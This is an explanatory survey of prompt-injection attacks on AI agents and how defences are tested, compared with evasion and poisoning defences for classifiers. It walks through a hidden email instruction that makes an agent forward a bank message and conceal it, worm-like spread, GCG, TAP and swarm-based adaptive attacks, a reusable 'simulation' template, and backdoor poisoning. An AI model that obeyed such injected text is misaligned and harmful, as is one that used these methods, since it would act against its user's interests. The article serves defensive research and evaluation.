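# Defences against attacks on AI agents compared with evasion and poisoning defences for classifiers

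## Attacks on classifiers, attacks on agents, and what makes a defence mature

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. For most of its history, the field focused on classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, while camera software that recognises road signs, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, has more. An attacker can change a classifier's input while it is in use (evasion) or change the data it learns from (poisoning).

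AI agents are a more recent target. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a language model, carries out the actions the model selects, and feeds the results back to it. Companies now connect agents to email accounts, web browsers and code. An outsider who can place text where an agent will read it can try to redirect what the agent does, an attack called prompt injection.

Researchers have proposed defences against all of these attacks. For classifiers, they have standard ways to describe an attacker, shared tests, and in some cases proofs that an attack within a stated limit will fail. They have much less of this for agents. Classifiers are still not safe, but researchers know much more about how and when classifier defences fail than they do about agent defences.

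### Evasion and poisoning

In the best-known image example of evasion, Eykholt and colleagues computed a pattern of black and white stickers, stuck it on real signs, and got a road-sign classifier to misread them. A passing driver would have seen a slightly vandalised sign and still known what it meant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this attack and many others.

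How does anyone find such a pattern? The simplest case is an attacker who has a full copy of the model. Write x for the original image, y for its correct class and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε caps it. Under one common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, a cap of 8 means that no pixel may move by more than 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. To find δ, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how much the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Then the attacker moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient sign method does this once, while projected gradient descent does it many times in small steps and pulls the image back inside the cap after each one.

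An attacker without a copy of the model can send it images and learn from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Stickers don't fit the small-ε assumption very well, because they change a small part of the image by a lot. Their pattern also has to work at different distances, angles and light levels.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model learns. Spam filters were among the first targets. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked Bayesian filters, which count how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. They wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. Once the filter had learned from these messages, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail.

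In a hypothetical example of poisoning, a spam filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "agenda" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word is 20 times as common in legitimate mail, so its presence is good evidence that a message is harmless. An attacker then adds 200 messages containing "agenda" to the spam training data. The word now appears in 205 of 1,200 spam messages, or 17%, against 10% of legitimate ones, so it has become evidence of spam. The attacker controls about 9% of the training data and has not altered the filter directly.

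Vassilev and colleagues recount that around 2016, several groups sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let later malicious mail through. The groups could attempt this because Google kept updating the filter on new mail.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants behaviour which appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. It appeared to work normally on images without the patch, which is why ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors.

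### An email agent, step by step

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a user, Mara, asks her email agent to summarise the morning's unread messages and add any meetings to her calendar.

The agent software first assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools (read the inbox, send a message, add a calendar entry) and Mara's request. The language model takes this prompt as input and outputs text that names a tool, in this case the one that reads the inbox. The software runs that tool, which returns four messages, and adds their full text to the prompt. It then calls the model again, and the model selects the next action based on everything now in the prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final answer for Mara instead of another tool call.

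One of the four messages comes from a stranger. It looks like a newsletter, but its last lines, in white text on a white background, contain an instruction to forward the latest message from Mara's bank to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. When the software adds the tool's results to the prompt, the model receives this injected text along with Mara's own request. If the model then calls the send tool, the software carries out the call with Mara's account and permissions, and she gets a summary of the four messages that doesn't mention the forwarding.

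An attacker who knows a user's email address can email instructions to the user's AI agent without a password or access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues give an example identified by researchers, in which the agent forwards emails to the attacker's inbox, and they describe variants. The attacker can encode the instruction so that it doesn't look like one, or include only a pointer that leads the agent to a web page with the rest. An injected email can also direct the agent to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

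A language model can act on a sentence in an emailed newsletter because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). It produces its output from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the marks are tokens too, and the weighting is a learned tendency, so nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the email only as material to summarise.

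Database software once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model, however, combines the data channel and the instruction channel, as Vassilev and colleagues put it. Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email is not an option, because people often want an agent to act on their mail. A user might reasonably ask it to "do what Tom asks in his last message".

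The damage also differs from that in the road sign example. A fooled classifier produces one wrong label from a fixed set, while a fooled agent can take any series of actions that its tools allow.

### Who is attacking whom

Three different problems go under the heading of agent security, and a defence against one may do nothing for the others.

From here on, "prompt injection" means an attack by a third party. Mara is the victim of such an attack. A jailbreak comes from the user, who rewords a request until the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. It targets the developer's safeguards, and any harm usually falls on someone other than the user. The terms are often confused because Vassilev and colleagues call attacks by the user "direct prompt injection" and attacks by a third party "indirect prompt injection". They make the same distinction, though, and note that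 the primary user is the victim in many indirect attacks.

The remaining problem is harm that an agent causes without an attacker, such as deleting files because that was the quickest way to make a test pass. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), separates this problem from attacks. One of its categories covers adversarial attacks during training or use, such as indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. Another covers models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor. A third covers uncompromised models that still threaten security, for example by exploiting a badly specified goal.

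Injection is an attack on the agent's user, while jailbreaks and unprompted misbehaviour are not, and this affects which defences work. Asking Mara to approve each outgoing message could stop the forwarded bank email, but approval is useless against a jailbreak because the person approving is the attacker. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still forward the bank email, because forwarding an email is not in itself harmful and the problem is that an attacker, rather than Mara, asked for it.

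### How NIST treats the two fields

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025, published in March 2025) covers both kinds of system, which allows a rough comparison. One part covers what Vassilev and colleagues call predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and another covers generative AI, which includes language models and the agents built on them.

For evasion, they single out three families of defence that have held up against strong attacks. Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomized smoothing has the classifier label many noisy copies of an input and return the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result. Formal verification applies mathematical proof to the network itself.

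Classifier defences also have known limits. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of compute. Randomized smoothing also lowers accuracy, and it typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification scales badly to large networks and supports only certain operations.

Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting attacked inputs. Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 published classifier defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. These failures count in the field's favour because the defences were described precisely enough for others to rebuild and break them. They also led to the guidelines for testing new defences.

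The treatment of poisoning is longer, with separate mitigations for each type of attack:

| Poisoning attack | Main defences in the taxonomy | Limits the taxonomy admits |
|---|---|---|
| Degrading the whole model | Cleaning the training data; training methods that tolerate bad examples | The damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but often only after training |
| Changing the answer on a few chosen inputs | Access controls, records of where data came from, differential privacy (limiting the influence of any one example) | "Notoriously challenging"; an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup; lower accuracy |
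| Planting a backdoor | Cleaning the data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the finished model, certified defences | Mostly designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers; some data cleaning fails on malware classifiers |
| Corrupting the model directly | Rules that discard suspicious updates when many parties train one model together | Motivated attackers can get around the rules |

Nelson and colleagues proposed cleaning training data by adding each example in turn and discarding it if the model's accuracy falls. This works when a single bad example does visible damage, but less well when an attacker spreads the damage over many examples that each look harmless. Vassilev and colleagues concede that data cleaning in general copes poorly with stealthy attacks.

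The section on agent security, by contrast, has two paragraphs. One describes the loop, and the other points out that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, that tools make the consequences worse, and that security research on agents "is still in its early stages". The section doesn't list defences for agents or discuss their limits.

NIST has a separate section on mitigations for indirect prompt injection, which apply to agents. They include training models to rank instructions by source, detectors, and ways of marking untrusted text in the prompt. The section is about half a page long, and the main limitation it gives is the general one that current mitigations do not fully protect against all attacker techniques. NIST therefore suggests that designers build systems on the assumption that injection can happen, for instance by giving separate models different permissions.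 Elsewhere, NIST mentions AgentDojo, a framework for measuring how vulnerable agents are to injection.

They don't present classifiers as a solved problem either. They stress that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that the case for many mitigations is that they seem to work. Certificates for classifiers offer real guarantees, but only against small, precisely bounded changes, which don't include a sticker on a road sign.

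The taxonomy is about a year and a half old, which is a long time in research on agents. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide deck on the same material, repeats the verdict on agents and names one specific defence, CaMeL. Official questions have since become more specific. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers which controls could secure agents and how mature those controls were "in research and in practice".

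The responses suggest that the field agrees more about the problem than about the remedy. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose novel security threats and that established cybersecurity practice remains relevant but needs adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's separate reading of the filings, reports that respondents' consensus top threat was indirect prompt injection and that they considered defences inside the model insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, called for more research on resilience to prompt injection and noted significant gaps in guidance on how agents should get access to tools (*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security*, 2026). These are opinions from interested parties rather than measurements,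 but developers who sell agents have little to gain from exaggerating how much remains unknown.

### Five criteria for a mature defence

CAISI asked about maturity without defining it, and people use the word loosely. The five criteria for maturity below were made for this comparison, and neither NIST nor any other body has adopted them. Each corresponds to a way a published defence can mislead the people who rely on it. A defence can meet some of the criteria and miss others.

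1. A stated threat model.
2. A strong attack that different researchers use in common to test defences.
3. A guarantee, or failing that a measurement that others can reproduce.
4. A known cost in utility.
5. Evidence from use.

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For an image classifier, the attacker might have a full copy of the model, want any wrong label, and be able to change each pixel by at most 8 steps. This precision is useful because a test can then show that a claimed defence fails. A threat model for Mara's agent could be just as specific. The attacker could be a stranger who can't see the agent's prompt, can send one email of up to 500 words, wants a message to leave the account, and may try 100 times. But agent defences have no agreed unit like the pixel cap, and the claim that a defence "protects against prompt injection" doesn't specify any of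 these details.

The history of the 13 broken defences shows why a strong common attack is needed. Inventors tend to test their own defences gently, usually without meaning to. A shared attack makes defences comparable and weak tests easy to spot. For agents, the shared attacks so far include AgentDojo and the results of public contests. The largest contests are recent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long contest against agents built on 22 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later one, and its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes. A contest gives a good picture of what skilled people can do at one moment, but it is harder to repeat than a program that anyone can run. CAISI has also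 warned, from its own experiments on hijacked agents, that tests need to adapt because new attacks may work where known ones have stopped working.

The strongest guarantee is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a system's output. Where no proof is available, a defence needs careful measurement. For agents, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Zou and colleagues collected 1.8 million attempts, of which a little over 60,000, or about 3.3%, made an agent violate its policy.

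But attackers try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are neither independent nor equally good. The contest's 3.3% rate averages over everything the contestants tried. The organisers also used the contest data to build a deliberately hard benchmark, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested. Both rates count violations of an agent's policy, which is a broader category than harm to its user. A success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts and the source of the attacks.

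Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with the defence. For classifiers the equivalent is accuracy on clean data, which researchers routinely report. The loss of utility is harder to measure for agents because it depends on which tasks are counted. A rule that forbids Mara's agent to send anything doesn't reduce utility if she only wants summaries, but it makes the agent useless if she wants it to answer her mail.

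Classifier defences do worst on evidence from use. Vassilev and colleagues document real attacks, which rarely resemble those in the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used gradients. So we can learn less than we would like from two decades of work on optimised attacks about how a defended classifier fares against real criminals, who use whatever method takes the least effort.

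The yardstick comes mostly from the history of classifiers, so it is somewhat biased towards them. To reduce this bias, the third criterion can be met with a reproducible measurement instead of a proof, since requiring proofs would decide the comparison in advance. The fifth criterion favours agents, because ordinary security measures such as permissions and access controls have a long record outside machine learning, and some of that record can carry over to agents. The remaining bias seems tolerable, because anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account needs to know what an attacker can do, how often attacks succeed and what drawbacks the protection has, regardless of which field these questions came from.

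### Maturity and strength

A mature defence can be weak. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean road signs correctly. After adversarial training it gets 85 right, and 60 of those stay right when the strongest public attack may change each pixel by a small fixed amount. Other laboratories repeat the test and get the same figures. The threat model is explicit, the attack is standard, the measurement is reproducible, and the loss of accuracy on clean signs is known to be five in a hundred. The defence meets every criterion for maturity except evidence of use on real roads. But under attack it misreads 25 of the 85 signs it would otherwise read correctly, so no responsible manufacturer would let a car depend on it alone. Because the manufacturer knows how weak the defence is, it can add a map or a second sensor, or decide not to ship.

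The opposite case is a new filter for prompt injection. Its makers test it on 500 known injections, and it blocks all of them. This result looks much better than the classifier's. If future attacks were random draws from the same source as those 500, the filter's true failure rate would probably be below 3 in 500, or 0.6%, by a standard rule of thumb.

However, future attacks will not be random draws, because an attacker who notices that the filter blocks one wording will try another, or will translate the instruction, encode it, or split it between an email and a web page. Results on the list of 500 don't show how well the filter copes with someone who is trying to get past it. They also don't show how many legitimate emails it would stop, since a filter that blocked every email would have earned the same perfect score. Some legitimate emails, such as a colleague's "please forward this to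 the whole team", look much like injections, so the makers would also need to run a few thousand ordinary emails through the filter to estimate how many it stops.

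## How defences are tested: fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Researchers studying image classifiers were the first to find that stopping known attacks proves little about a defence, and they took several years to settle on a test that most of them accepted. Researchers studying agents now know that their old tests were too easy, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

### How classifier research found a common attack

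Before 2018, researchers proposing a new classifier defence typically ran projected gradient descent or a similar attack against the defended model, found that the attack failed, and concluded that the model was robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several recent defences had only hidden the gradient from the attack.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. The images that fool the classifier still exist, but this attack can't find them. Athalye and colleagues got round such defences by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, then putting it back when checking whether the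 altered image worked. This is possible because a rounded image looks much like the original. Against defences that made random changes to the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

After this, reviewers could reasonably expect anyone proposing a defence to test it with attacks designed for it. But people who are good at inventing defences are not always good at breaking them, and a badly tuned attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) addressed much of this problem by running several attacks in turn and setting their step sizes automatically. One of the attacks doesn't use gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't help. An image counts as safe only if every attack fails on it. RobustBench, a public ranking from the same year, applies AutoAttack to many models under the same limit on pixel changes. This let researchers compare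 defences by robust accuracy, the share of images a model still labels correctly under attack.

A standard attack is only a minimum test, though. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that it is easy to build a weak defence that happens to stop one particular attack. Unusual defences therefore still need an attack made for them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that image classifiers were unusual. In most of computer security, skilled people find the best attacks with the help of software. With images, a short program that needed little computation broke defences far better than any person could. Researchers then expected the same with language models, but the programs were much less reliable.

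### Why gradients help less with text

If an attacker makes a pixel one step brighter, the model's error changes by a small, fairly predictable amount. Text can't be changed this gradually. An attacker can replace "invoice" with "meeting" but can't move a tenth of the way between them.

Gradient attacks on language models rely on an estimate instead. Inside the model, each token corresponds to a list of numbers called its embedding, written e. Let L be the attacker's loss, which falls as the output the attacker wants becomes more likely. The effect of replacing token a with token b is then roughly

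L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The approximation is good for small moves, but swapping a token is a large one, so the estimate is often wrong. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses it only to draw up a shortlist of swaps. It then runs the model on each candidate, keeps the best and starts again.

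This takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG uses 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to tune a string of only 20 tokens, which comes to 256,000 queries. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of that length, and the search covers almost none of them.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GCG on agents, using 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It succeeded in about 24% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. To see how much the gradient contributes, they also ran the same program on part of the test with random swaps instead of swaps chosen using the gradient. The random version did about as well, succeeding in roughly 33% of trials, compared with roughly 25% for the gradient version.

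An outsider can't compute gradients for a commercial model because its weights are secret. The usual workaround is to tune an attack on a public model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Hofer and colleagues found that strings tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded in less than 2% of trials on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP) was more successful. One language model writes attacks in ordinary prose, a second scores how close each came to working, and the first then revises the most promising ones. TAP needs no access to the target model's weights. It succeeded in about 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B and just under 5% on GPT-5, and it took less computing time than GCG.

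But TAP's results depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. Hofer and colleagues used TAP to search for attack text that would work across many tasks. When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of trials on Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them. With GPT-5 as the target, the same switch cut the success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%. A researcher who had only GPT-5-mini could have concluded that GPT-5 was nearly immune. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attacking model is weak.

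### AgentDojo and the trouble with a fixed list

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the closest thing agent research has to a shared test. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. The workspace, for example, has 40 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 6 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal gives 240 test cases in the workspace. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 test cases.

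While the agent works on the user's task, a tool returns data containing the attacker's text. Afterwards, a short program inspects the simulated accounts and checks whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program instead of another language model because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the model judging it too. They report how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. The task completion rates help readers identify defences that stop attacks only by crippling the agent.

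This test was hard for the models of 2024, which solved under 66% of the tasks even with no attacker present. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models also tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo to be a framework that others would add attacks to. They noted at the time that existing injections were mostly generic, unlike AutoAttack, which optimises its attacks against the model being tested. But many researchers kept using the attacks that came with AgentDojo, and developers' models came to resist them. The Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) says that by mid-2025 such fixed attacks no longer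 succeeded on new frontier models.

Nasr and colleagues' results show that testing with a fixed attack can make a model look much safer than it is. They took 80 AgentDojo cases and ran the benchmark's standard attack against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. It never succeeded. They then used a search program to write new attacks for each case, and it succeeded in 75% of them. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the search in all of them.

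Newer benchmarks still show differences between models, at least for a while. *INFUSE* (2026) reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost 22 percentage points of utility under attack, so its users would be fairly well protected from the attacker's goal but would often not get their work done.

### Twenty defences against attackers who adapt

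Two papers from 2025 tested published defences for language models by designing an attack for each and reporting how often it succeeded. Athalye and colleagues had already done roughly the same for image classifiers.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences. Three were detectors. Four changed the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, or by paraphrasing that text to break up any tuned attack string. The last trained the model on failed attacks. Zhan and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence. Against a detector, they searched for a string that would both make the agent obey and evade detection. Against paraphrasing, they searched for a string that would still work after being paraphrased.

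All eight defences failed more than half the time on a set of 100 cases. One of the two agents, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had looked quite safe because ordinary injections succeeded only 9% of the time, even with no defence. Attacks designed for a specific defence succeeded against this agent more than 50% of the time with that defence in place.

Zhan and colleagues, however, used small models with public weights and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence. Gradient search works best under these conditions, and later results from Hofer and colleagues suggest that the same strings would do little against a large commercial model. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences affected ordinary use. Their results are good evidence that the eight defences add little by themselves, but weaker evidence of how often a real product would fail.

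Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covered more ground. They tested twelve defences of four types:

- special instructions or markings in the prompt
- training on known attacks
- detectors
- hidden checks that rely on information the attacker is supposed not to have

Of the twelve defences, two mainly targeted jailbreaks and two others came with tests that didn't involve tools. The researchers tested the remaining eight on agents in AgentDojo.

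Each of their automated attackers repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results, selects the best attempts so far, and updates its approach. For the agent tests, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using feedback from the target, with up to 800 queries per case. For most of the other tests, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts on each example. They used gradients against only one defence and describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable.

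Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two defences that changed the prompt had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. One of the hidden checks failed in 76% of cases even when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95% when the attacker had read the paper describing it.

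These headline rates depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, compared with 75% without a defence. The 47% rate was for a defence that marks out untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues write that such defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, which seems too strong given their own figure. They expect that a larger budget would raise the rates against GPT-5 Mini, and they may well be right, but they didn't test this.

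They also left out systems that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen cases, an attack on such a system is bound to fail. Their results therefore concern defences that try to make the model, or a filter beside it, recognise an attack, and don't show that every possible defence fails.

People remained better at this than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours people, since it sets hundreds of them against one run of a program. But the best single participant to attempt all 29 also did better than the program, succeeding in 75%.

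### Contests and attacks over several rounds

The injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered twice as much prize money, $40,000. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave the participant one place to put text, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page, and one harmful action to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attempt also failed if the agent's final reply gave the user any sign of what had happened.

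Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would have been higher if the attacks had not had to stay hidden, since Gemini carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts. Other conditions helped the attackers, who, unlike a stranger emailing Mara, could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use.

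They also replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. One template, which tells the agent it is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

The organisers have kept the contest going, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is progress, but once the attacks are collected and replayed, they are again a fixed list that developers can train against.

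*Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured how much adapting matters while keeping everything else the same. Language models attacked agents in 21 scenarios, and each attacker could read the agent's earlier replies. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so only the attacker could learn from them. This is realistic for an agent that handles each email separately, but less so for a company that watches for repeated attacks.

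Jain and colleagues also give a reason to distrust rankings based on a single average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but on one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The average would be a poor guide for a buyer whose use resembles that scenario. Across the 21 scenarios, the rankings of the models agreed only weakly.

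### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

Fixed lists of attacks were no longer useful as tests, and attacks from contests were becoming less useful too. So in November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues asked whether prompt injection was still a problem for the best models. They built a new set of 100 scenarios and a stronger attacker.

Each scenario combines two unrelated kinds of tool. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker places text in the result of the last booking step to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health app. The attacker's goals were deliberately chosen to do little harm. A model that refuses to send a password to a stranger may be responding to the fact that the text came from an outsider, or only to the danger of sending passwords. Harmless goals rule out the second explanation. An attack counted as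 a success only if the agent called the right tool with the right numbers and almost exactly the right text.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 attacks, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. The agents received a score after every test, with partial credit for near misses, and could read a leaderboard of the best attempts and share notes. Each team began with a strategy from a collection that had worked against an older Gemini model. A scenario counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

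The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues used four Gemini models as attackers. The first column of figures is for the least capable model, and the other two columns are for the most capable.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
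| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when any of three Gemini Flash models attacked it, and in about 97% when the attacker was Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. A tester without access to Argon would have thought it almost unbreakable. When Argon attacked itself with the full budget, the attacks succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios. The three models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in about 1% of scenarios, although they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

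These figures don't translate directly into the risk for someone using a product built on one of these models. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, which a customer would normally have. Harmless goals probably make attacks easier too, since Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that injections rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive. A stranger who emails Mara also gets no score after each attempt and can't rerun the same moment 320 times, but could rehearse on a personal account with the same product and send only the version that worked.

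Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with Google's outside defences switched on. They used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and GLM-5.3 as the attacker. Their attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. That is far below the rates in the table, but the scenarios, attacker and budget were also different, so the gap can't all be attributed to the outside defences. Nobody has published a test of the full swarm against Argon with its normal protections in place, which is the test that would help a buyer most.

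Most researchers who build adaptive attackers for agents keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse, which makes it hard to establish a standard public attack like AutoAttack. In the same test, the only reproducible public attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could find, from a toolkit called Prompt Siren, broke 2 of the 80 scenarios. A small laboratory with a new defence can therefore run a public attack that is too weak, or build a strong one itself and get results that others can't easily compare.

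### What repeated attempts add up to

All of these tests give the attacker more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 150, this is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. If attacks on 100 agents have an average success rate of 1%, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, 150 attempts per agent will break about 78 of them. But the average is also 1% if one agent fails every time and the other 99 never do, and then 150 attempts per agent break only one.

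Real results lie in between. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been evenly spread and independent, about 30 of the scenarios would have had at least one successful attack. In fact, 13 did. Some of the difference comes from contestants spending more time on some scenarios than others, but some scenarios were probably much harder. Hofer and colleagues also found that successes on GPT-5 were clustered. Attacks written for one specific task and attacks written to work on many tasks had nearly the same average success rate, 4.5% and 4.7%, but over repeated runs the task-specific attacks succeeded on about 14% of the task pairs and the general attacks on 30%.

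Attackers who learn cause the opposite error, making projections from early queries overestimate resistance. Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries. If later queries had been no more effective than earlier ones, it would have resisted in about 74% after 320, but it resisted in 66%. With only 100 scenarios, part of that gap could be chance, but a gap in this direction is expected when attackers read each other's notes.

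## Adversarial training: from image classifiers to agents

Developers can use a strong attack to train a model as well as to test it. This is called adversarial training, and companies that make language models now use versions of it against prompt injection.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a classifier's average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the error on each image with the error on the worst allowed version of that image:

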